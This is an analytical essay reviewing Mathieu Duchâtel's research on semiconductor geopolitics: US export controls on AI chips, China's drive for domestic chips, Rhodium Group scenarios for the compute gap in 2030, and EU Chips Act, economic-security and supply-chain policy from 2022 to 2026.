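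That goal covers every manufacturer in the United States, not just TSMC, so it is not directly comparable with Duchâtel's 20%. It still looks out of reach. Taiwan made nearly 90% of the world's chips below 7 nm in 2026, which left little more than 10% for all other countries combined, according to Institut Montaigne's *Semiconductors in EU–Taiwan Relations*, the press release for a paper by Duchâtel. The new money could eventually take TSMC's American share above 20%, but a factory announced in 2026 and built as slowly as the first one in Arizona would start production only around 2030. Duchâtel's estimate for that year therefore remains plausible unless TSMC builds much faster.

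So far the United States has not withdrawn its protection from Taiwan. Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, noted that Trump had accused Taiwan of stealing the American chip industry and had pressed its companies to invest. But it found no evidence that he intended to abandon the island, and it found broad support for Taiwan in Congress and industry. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argued in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Trump could not reduce support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI ambitions. Matej Šimalčík of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) was more cautious and thought Taiwan could worry a little less "at least for now".

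Šimalčík's caution seems justified. Powers-Riggs himself describes Trump's signals on Taiwan as mixed, and an American interest in chips does not commit the United States to defending the island. Abandoning Taiwan would hurt the United States because it relies on the island's chips, but each advanced factory that opens in Arizona slightly reduces that reliance.

### Chinese chips for Chinese models

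In *Semiconductors*, published in Institut Montaigne's China Trends series, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) recount how US controls changed from month to month in 2025. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China in April and restricted exports of chip-design (EDA) software in May. In July it allowed H20 sales again, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its Chinese revenue. It also lifted the software restriction that month, when China agreed to speed up shipments of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need.

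The EDA episode exposes a gap in Duchâtel's 2022 forecast. He had expected this chokepoint, among others, to hold under strict enforcement, but Washington gave it up within about two months because China had a chokepoint of its own. At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan. The United States postponed for a year a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies, and China deferred new controls on rare earths. By November Duchâtel saw some triumphalism in China about such retaliation. He warned that China planned to give civilian buyers general licences while restricting supplies to foreign defence companies, and that many countries had yet to work out what this meant for their armed forces.

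Duchâtel compared China's semiconductor policy to a "relentless steamroller". He listed its targets for 2030, including annual chip sales above 2.4 trillion yuan (about 288 billion euros), half of the world's mature-node capacity and breakthroughs in 3 to 5 nm production. But in his essay in the same issue, he attributed most of these figures to Li Xianjun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and acknowledged that they might be Li's personal forecasts rather than government objectives.

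*System Thinking and China's Drive in AI Chips* largely summarises Chinese authors. One of its sources, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, explains why a country with weaker chips might design its AI models and chips together. Developers tune a model to the hardware they have. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek optimised its V3 model for Nvidia's H800, and its founder said he had stockpiled tens of thousands of Nvidia processors since 2021. Moving such a model to Huawei's Ascend chips means redesigning algorithms and rebuilding the software tools used in training. Developers have little reason to do that while Nvidia's chips are available, so Huawei has fewer customers and learns less about what models need.

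In the summer of 2025, Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed an alliance in Shanghai to solve this problem. Its showpiece was Step 3, a model from the Shanghai company StepFun that was adapted to Huawei's Ascend 910B from the start. The Guancha article describes this approach as "system thinking" and a Chinese advantage, but says the real "DeepSeek moment" has yet to come because Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia. American companies were training models on clusters of up to 100,000 processors, while Chinese developers had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

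The Chinese government creates demand for domestic chips. In the summer of 2025 it extended a Shanghai rule to the whole country, requiring publicly owned data centres to buy half their chips from Chinese producers. In November it ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign components, and officials would decide case by case on the others. Duchâtel compares this to the public contracts that once helped Huawei become a world leader in telecommunications. According to Duchâtel and Sel, data centres with Chinese chips also get cheaper energy.

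In September 2025, Huawei announced a three-year plan to challenge Nvidia, starting by doubling production of its Ascend 910C chip by 2026. Duchâtel cites a Bloomberg estimate that Huawei's coming chips would deliver only 6% of the performance of Nvidia's best. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's current lead at five to eight times and expects it could reach 17 times by 2027. Six percent is about one seventeenth, so Bloomberg's estimate matches Feith's 2027 figure if it compares the chips that both companies plan to sell. Feith also says that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for three months, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

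Some Chinese authors hope to avoid this race by improving how chips are combined and packaged, where they believe countries start from a more equal position. Duchâtel doubts that they do. TSMC is far ahead in advanced packaging, as are South Korean companies in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. Huawei is working on both with the packaging company Tongfu and the memory maker CXMT.

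### Would China change course if controls were eased?

Duchâtel's main conclusion from the Chinese texts is that US policy no longer affects China's goals: "Access or no access, the ultimate goal remains the same." Hao Min, a law professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, compares chips with optical instruments, which China once bought from the West at exorbitant prices and then learned to make. Hao expects Washington to relax its controls once Chinese products perform almost as well at a similar cost. Li Xianjun complains that Chinese policy focuses too much on American chokepoints and too little on competitiveness.

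Published Chinese articles are weak evidence for this, because an author who thought China should settle for American chips would have trouble saying so. Duchâtel acknowledges that doubts "are to remain hidden from foreign view". The Chinese government's actions soon provided better evidence for his conclusion. Duchâtel and Sel report that when the United States allowed exports of some of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chips, the Chinese government took protectionist measures so that domestic chips would still find buyers.

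It applies to the government more than to Chinese companies, which kept using American chips where they could. Some rented computing power in foreign data centres, so they did not need to import the chips. Other Chinese authors cited by Duchâtel write that a shortage of computing power was causing "serious slowdowns" in AI research. Easier access to American chips would therefore help Chinese AI in the short run, even if the government remained as determined to replace Nvidia.

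### Do the controls work?

In March 2026, Duchâtel and Sel saw signs that export controls had so far preserved the American lead in computing power. Huawei could not match Nvidia's designs, SMIC had trouble getting satisfactory yields, and Chinese toolmakers struggled to supply reliable machines. But sanctions had also given Chinese suppliers a chance to try out their products in place of Western ones. Chinese equipment makers were gaining so much market share that the US Congress was moving to curb their exports.

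Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report published in September, that controls can delay China, as Duchâtel and Sel describe, but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner concludes that the United States should therefore combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation.

A lead in computing power has also not produced an equally large lead in AI models. In the Rhodium Group report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but level with China in AI models. The strongest models are still American, but their lead is only a few months. The controls have failed if their purpose was to keep Chinese AI two or three generations behind. The lead in computing power is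 a better measure of their success than the gap between models if the purpose was to limit how many models China can train and how widely it can use them.

On 16 October 2026, China published draft rules that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026). The rules would cover the source code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of large models above a performance threshold. Chinese companies have often published their models' weights for anyone to download.

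Trade representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In November, the United States tightened its own controls with a Commerce Department rule that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing power, as Kurland (2026) explains in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. The rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December.

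Enforcement had been poor until then. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control office. The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in late November, after leaks had caused a scandal and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. Duchâtel's condition that controls be strictly enforced has therefore largely not been met for AI chips.

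Rhodium Group estimates what stricter enforcement would achieve. In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the United States stops smuggling, enforces the limits on remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

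| US policy | China expands chip production slowly | China expands chip production quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two is more likely. The American debate is partly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The US developer Anthropic and many China hawks believe that it could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, and that the United States can safely slow its own development only if controls also slow China. Huang and others see it as a normal step in AI development and argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance faster. Duchâtel has published little on AI governance or safety, and none of the titles Institut Montaigne lists under his name up to spring 2026 is about either.

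Duchâtel's work offers some support to both sides of the disagreement over self-reliance. If China expands its chip production at the same speed whatever Washington does, strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns of the table. But if strict controls turn a slow Chinese expansion into a fast one, as Huang's argument implies, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Duchâtel's finding that China's goals are fixed supports the first assumption. His observation with Sel that sanctions brought Chinese suppliers new customers supports the second, because those customers can help China reach the same goals sooner. Even then, strict controls would give the United States a larger lead in 2027, which Rhodium Group estimates at 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the transactional policy. That difference matters most if Anthropic is right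 about how soon the decisive period will come.

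## What Europe should do, 2022 to 2026

Until 2022, EU governments could subsidise chip research much more easily than chip production. EU law restricts state aid to industry because the richest member states could otherwise outbid the rest. The main exception was aid to less developed regions, which is why the chipmaker GlobalFoundries settled in Dresden. Europe's share of world chip production capacity fell from 24% in 2000 to 8% in 2021.

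In February 2022 the European Commission proposed the Chips Act, which relaxed the rules for semiconductors. Duchâtel published two papers the following month, one on supporting Europe's chip industry and one on keeping sensitive technology from the Chinese army.

### The first Chips Act

Duchâtel (2022), in *Semiconductors in Europe*, saw the new state aid rules as the cornerstone of the act. They let a member state subsidise a factory that was the first of its kind in the EU, for example in its node or materials, and cover the whole "funding gap", the sum without which the factory would not exist in Europe. In return, the Commission could require subsidised factories to fill priority orders in a supply crisis. Ifri's *Fishing for Chips* (2022) also called the act a real break in European industrial policy.

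The draft did not make clear how to measure the gap. Suppose a company expects a small profit from a factory in Germany and a much larger one from the same factory in Arizona. There is no gap if the German factory only has to be viable, but the gap is large if it has to match the Arizona factory's profit. Duchâtel wanted the Commission to use the second test, which is closer to how companies choose a site. But under that test, European taxpayers have to pay more each time Washington raises its subsidies.

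The Commission spoke of 43 billion euros. Duchâtel could trace only 6.4 to 7.2 billion of that to the EU budget, and part of his figure depends on an assumed share of a general investment fund going to chips. The EU money was for research and innovation, so national governments and companies would have to pay for the factories. This favoured countries with large budgets, above all Germany.

The Commission also wanted Europe to make 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. World output was forecast to double by then, so Europe would have to quadruple its production. Duchâtel thought this unlikely but defended the target because it had helped remove legal obstacles to state aid. The European Court of Auditors was just as doubtful in its 2025 report on the EU's microchip strategy, which cited a Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030. Intel announced the most ambitious project, an advanced factory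 in Magdeburg, in March 2022 and cancelled it in July 2025.

In 2021, Duchâtel left open whether Europe should build an advanced foundry. He later wanted one as a "flagship project", arguing that few European companies can design the most advanced chips because no factory in Europe makes them. That explanation is doubtful, since Nvidia and Qualcomm became leading designers while relying on factories in Asia. According to *Mister Chips goes to Brussels*, an academic article on the act, the success of industrial policy depends on companies that are already competitive, or nearly so, and on goals that fit existing institutions. Europe has such companies in power chips, sensors and lithography, but not in advanced foundries.

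His other proposals come closer to meeting this test. He wanted to concentrate training in Grenoble, Dresden and Eindhoven, while the Commission planned a competence centre in every member state. He also wanted more clean rooms, the dust-free spaces where chips are made, because the optics company Nil Technology had gone to Singapore for lack of one in Europe. He recommended that the EU learn from China's Big Fund, despite its reputation for waste, because the fund could direct money to one part of the supply chain at a time.

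### Controls with Japan and the United States

*Technology transfers* (Duchâtel 2022) describes how a Hong Kong company bought 75% of the Italian drone maker Alpi Aviation in 2018. Italian police later found that the buyer had registered only two months before the deal, had paid far too much and was a front for two Chinese state-owned companies. They discovered the sale by chance during another investigation. The EU has since set up a system for screening foreign investment, but it would not necessarily catch a similar case, because the Commission can only give an opinion, and only after a member state has noticed the deal.

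Western governments base their export control lists for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, on the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, including Russia, decide by consensus, and in 2020 they agreed on nothing. Duchâtel took up a Japanese proposal under which the few countries that make a product would agree on controls among themselves and then share the result with the larger group. He also wanted experts from the EU, Japan and the United States to draw up non-binding lists of emerging technologies.

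Duchâtel did not expect this to be easy, because European companies still distrusted American motives. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the US Commerce Department approved 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for exports to Huawei and SMIC. European companies that needed American permission often waited without an explanation or anyone to contact. He proposed that the EU and Japan jointly calculate what unfair US licensing cost their industries.

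The evidence was weakest on universities. Duchâtel cited an Australian estimate that the Chinese army had sponsored more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to train abroad between 2007 and 2018, some of whom hid their affiliation. But he acknowledged that the European evidence was anecdotal and recommended collecting data first.

Bauer and Pandya, in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, object that broad unilateral controls lose their effect over time and erode Western technological leadership. Duchâtel's proposal to coordinate controls in small groups partly addresses this, since a control is harder to evade when every producer applies it. He admitted that controls also spur Chinese innovation, but he already thought Xi wanted self-reliance regardless.

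The Commission took up several of these subjects in January 2024. According to Bruegel, it proposed revising investment screening, issued a white paper on export controls and proposed a recommendation on research security. By then European governments were also considering updating their control lists whenever every Wassenaar member except Russia agreed on a change.

### Economic security and de-risking

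In March 2022 Duchâtel recommended "selective securitization", which meant treating particular transactions as security matters and leaving the rest of trade with China alone. He explicitly preferred this to a general framework of "economic security", a term that was nearly taboo in Brussels because it sounded protectionist.

He soon adopted the term himself, and in April 2023, according to Institut Montaigne, he presented economic security as a concept that made sense of the EU's scattered measures and could win support for bolder ones. That year he published the commentaries *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* and, with Godement, *Europe's Economic Security and China: Where to Draw the Line*. In June the Commission proposed its own strategy, which covered fragile supply chains, technology leakage, the security of critical infrastructure and economic coercion.

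In *Demystifying Economic Security*, Duchâtel (2024) argues that governments should intervene only when a dependence or a loss of technology weakens the country's sovereignty or military power. He reasons that national security concerns the survival of the state, which a recession or a bankruptcy does not normally threaten. In 2014 and 2015, for example, the French government let the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent sell off its businesses, some of them to a Chinese company that later came under a state-owned defence group. Duchâtel thinks a government would probably judge such a sale quite differently today.

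This narrow view prevails in Europe. The United States, China and Japan take a broader one, in which competitiveness and technological superiority are themselves sources of power. The difference matters most for chips, because the same Nvidia processor can help develop self-driving cars and design weapons. Duchâtel asks whether Europe's view is too narrow for such technologies, but his paper still treats economic security as a matter of exceptional measures, which is close in substance to the selective approach of 2022.

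De-risking is the part of economic security that deals with supply chains. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen popularised the word, but companies carry out most of the de-risking and disagree about how to do it. In a 2023 survey of European companies in China, 18% had moved investments out of the country or were preparing to. Another 24% had moved more of their supply chain into China or planned to, often to protect themselves against the same political risks. Government policy can be just as contradictory. France subsidises battery factories to create jobs and reduce its dependence, but for now the factories make France more dependent on China for materials.

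Duchâtel cites Japan as a success. After China disrupted Japan's supply of rare earths following an incident at sea in 2010, Japan cut the Chinese share of that supply from 90% to 60% within a few years through mining investments in Australia, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. Japan knew exactly which materials it needed to replace, but Bruegel's *How to de-risk* argues that governments usually lack this knowledge. Even with good data, they will miss some dangerous dependencies and flag harmless ones, and a crisis can also spread through exports, foreign assets and finance. This is a serious objection to detailed product lists, but a weaker one to stockpiling obviously scarce materials.

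Duchâtel wanted voters to debate these questions before the European elections of June 2024. He identified five strategic issues that experts alone should not settle:

- the blind spots in the EU's economic security strategy
- Europe's position in a world order again divided between two powers
- cohesion among European countries
- easier cooperation between governments and companies
- democratic control over economic security policy

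### After Trump's return

The second of these issues became urgent when Trump returned to office in January 2025. A month later Duchâtel published a commentary titled *Europe's China Temptation Won't Pay Off*, rejecting the idea of turning to Beijing instead.

Duchâtel's earlier advice had relied heavily on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which the two sides set up in 2021. It had ten working groups and met at ministerial level twice a year. In 2022 he wanted Europe to use it to coordinate chip supplies, exchange information on investments and persuade Washington to treat European companies fairly. But Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, points out that its founders had kept contentious issues off the agenda. Ifri described the council's December 2022 meeting as a missed opportunity, since the two sides were negotiating elsewhere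 over US green subsidies and chip export controls.

The council was therefore a poor place to pursue Duchâtel's complaint about American licences. He had warned in 2022 that the council's promise should not hide the risk of Washington sacrificing European interests. In a May 2025 paper on lessons for Europe "With and Without the U.S.", he, Godement and their colleague Joseph Dellatte concluded that Europe needed a more coherent, autonomous and diversified economic foreign policy.

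### Chinese and American support for chips

By March 2026 the Commission was revising the Chips Act, and Duchâtel and Sel compared government support for semiconductors in Europe's two main competitors, China and the United States. They estimated that the Chinese government spent 87 to 140 billion euros between 2014 and 2024 and may spend another 60 billion. American support since 2022 could approach 100 billion, including up to 61 billion in fiscal support by 2026. They concluded that Chinese and American support are comparable in scale.

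The periods differ, however. If all the American money falls between 2022 and 2026, it comes to about 20 billion euros a year, against roughly 8 to 14 billion a year in China over the earlier decade. The Chinese total is also uncertain because much of the support comes as tax breaks. Factories making chips at 28 nm or below can pay no corporate income tax for up to ten years once they are profitable, and companies can deduct up to 120% of their research spending from taxable income.

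Spending does not guarantee results either. Bruegel judged in 2022 that China's spending had brought only limited success. Duchâtel and Sel are more impressed by how Washington combines money with pressure. It imposes tariffs on chips but exempts companies that invest in the United States, which turns investment into what they call a "strategic license to operate". The American industry association counts more than 140 new projects, worth over 540 billion euros, since the US CHIPS Act of 2022.

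Duchâtel and Sel also count $1.4 trillion in investment promises from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. That total overstates the support for chips, because South Korea's $350 billion deal focuses on shipbuilding and only part of Japan's $550 billion fund is for semiconductors.

Some of this policy targets Europe's strengths. In December 2025 the US government offered up to $150 million to xLight, a company developing light sources for EUV lithography, ASML's field. European companies are also moving investment to the United States. Nokia cited tariffs when it announced 3.39 billion euros of investment there.

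### The dispute over mature-node chips

Duchâtel and Sel think China threatens Europe most directly in mature-node chips. They expect China to have 39% of world capacity by 2027, a forecast Duchâtel had already used in 2024. They also compare 4 million wafers a month in China with 3.3 million planned elsewhere. That would give China 55% of the total, so the two comparisons must measure different things. The growth is mainly in power and analog chips, where European companies are strong. Duchâtel and Sel expect Chinese foundries to sell below world prices and outcompete European factories. STMicroelectronics and Bosch have already announced job cuts in Europe, citing Chinese competition and high costs such as energy.

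In *China's Mature Node Overcapacity*, an Ifri paper, Ebrahimi (2024) argues that fears of a flood of cheap Chinese chips are unfounded. Chinese producers already made 80% of their mature-node sales in China, and Ebrahimi expected Chinese demand to keep pace with production. SMIC's heavy reliance on Chinese buyers and its rising prices in 2026 fit this view.

But Ebrahimi does not think European chipmakers are safe. As Chinese buyers switch to local suppliers, Western companies lose customers in China and have to sell their chips elsewhere, which may push down world prices. The disagreement is mostly about how the damage reaches Europe, but this still matters for policy. A tariff on Chinese chips would protect Infineon or NXP in Europe but would not bring back their Chinese customers. Chinese chips also reach Europe inside finished products. Ebrahimi thinks measures against those products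 might help but need more study.

### Four proposals

Duchâtel and Sel first call for a European preference, under which access to public funding and major contracts would depend on how much of the value is created in the EU. Governments could require local content, reject suppliers that create excessive dependence, or set environmental standards that European factories meet more easily. The Commission had just proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act with a similar system for clean technology. Duchâtel and Sel want that system carefully adjusted before it is applied to chips.

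A local-content rule changes a purchase only when the buyer would have chosen something else, so at first it usually means a higher price or a worse product. Duchâtel and Sel themselves worry that complex and costly schemes will drive investors to the United States. In *The Imperative of International Cooperation for EU Competitiveness and Resilience*, Bauer, Zilli and Pandya argue more broadly for open markets, because technology industries depend on global customers, shared research and common standards. In chips, for example, a strict rule on European value could penalise a European company for using American design software or a Taiwanese foundry when Europe has no equivalent.

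The second proposal is tax breaks, which Duchâtel and Sel consider the missing element of European policy. They want the largest benefits to go to companies that invest heavily, expand production and succeed commercially. This would avoid failures like Wuhan Hongxin, which spent its money before making a chip. But a tax exemption is worth little to a start-up without profits, and Duchâtel argued in 2022 that start-ups were short of capital.

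The EU also has no tax powers of its own to use for this, and its competition law treats a national tax exemption like any other subsidy. Richer countries could afford larger exemptions, and state aid is already unbalanced. Germany accounted for 51% of the state aid that the Commission approved between February and December 2022, and France for 24%.

Third, Duchâtel and Sel propose a simple system of trusted suppliers. Foreign companies would get preferential access to European support if they invested substantially in factories and research in Europe and helped make its supply chains more resilient. This softens the first proposal, since a company like TSMC could qualify by building in Europe. It is also meant to use the EU's large market as Washington and Beijing use theirs. However, the United States can threaten companies with tariffs as well as reward them, while this proposal includes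 only rewards. The system would also need clear criteria to stay simple, and the EU's long dispute over high-risk telecoms suppliers suggests that governments will struggle to agree on them.

The fourth proposal is to create demand through public computing projects. The EU plans five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for artificial intelligence. Duchâtel and Sel want each to reserve part of its future capacity for European-designed hardware. The centres would get better access to the power grid and faster permits to make up for the initial difficulties. Duchâtel and Sel consider full independence from Nvidia neither realistic nor clever.

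This resembles China's rules for state-funded data centres, but China already had Huawei when it introduced them. As Duchâtel wrote in 2022, Europe has no large chip designer comparable to Nvidia or Broadcom. If the reserved share is too large, the centres will be slow and expensive to run, and if it is too small, no European designer will get enough orders to grow. European-designed chips would probably also come from TSMC's factories, so the policy would reduce dependence on Nvidia more than on Taiwan. Still, the proposal is the easiest of the four to test, because the EU can start with a small share in one centre and raise it if the chips work.

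### The G7 and Pax Silica

Duchâtel and Dellatte extended the argument beyond Europe in Institut Montaigne's *Economic Security and Supply-Chain Resilience*, published in May 2026 before the G7 summit in Évian. They recommended that G7 countries share intelligence on weak points in supply chains, carry out joint industrial projects and stop buying strategic goods on price alone. New mining and refining projects outside China need stable prices, but China can undercut them at any time. Governments could keep these projects alive by rewarding security and diversity of supply as well as low prices, though each would apply its own rules, sector by sector.

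The summit produced results mainly on raw materials. According to Ifri, the G7 committed to cutting its dependence on China for rare earths to at most 60% by 2030, and Japan led an initiative on joint stockpiles. Japan reached 60% years ago, but the target is hard for the EU to meet. Duchâtel said in 2024 that the EU depended on China for 99% of its rare earth imports.

The European Policy Centre's *The future of EU economic security lies beyond the G7* notes that G7 leaders have yet to agree on Chinese overcapacity. It describes the G7 as only one of several alliances Europe needs and argues that Pax Silica may be a better place to coordinate export controls. Pax Silica is an American initiative to build chip and AI supply chains among trusted partners, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The EU is set to join.

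Membership in Pax Silica would give Europe the joint controls that Duchâtel wanted in 2022, but in a group that Washington leads. Duchâtel and Sel describe Pax Silica as a way to align allies with American priorities, including expanding chipmaking in the United States. The EU would then coordinate its controls with a government that also competes with it for factories.
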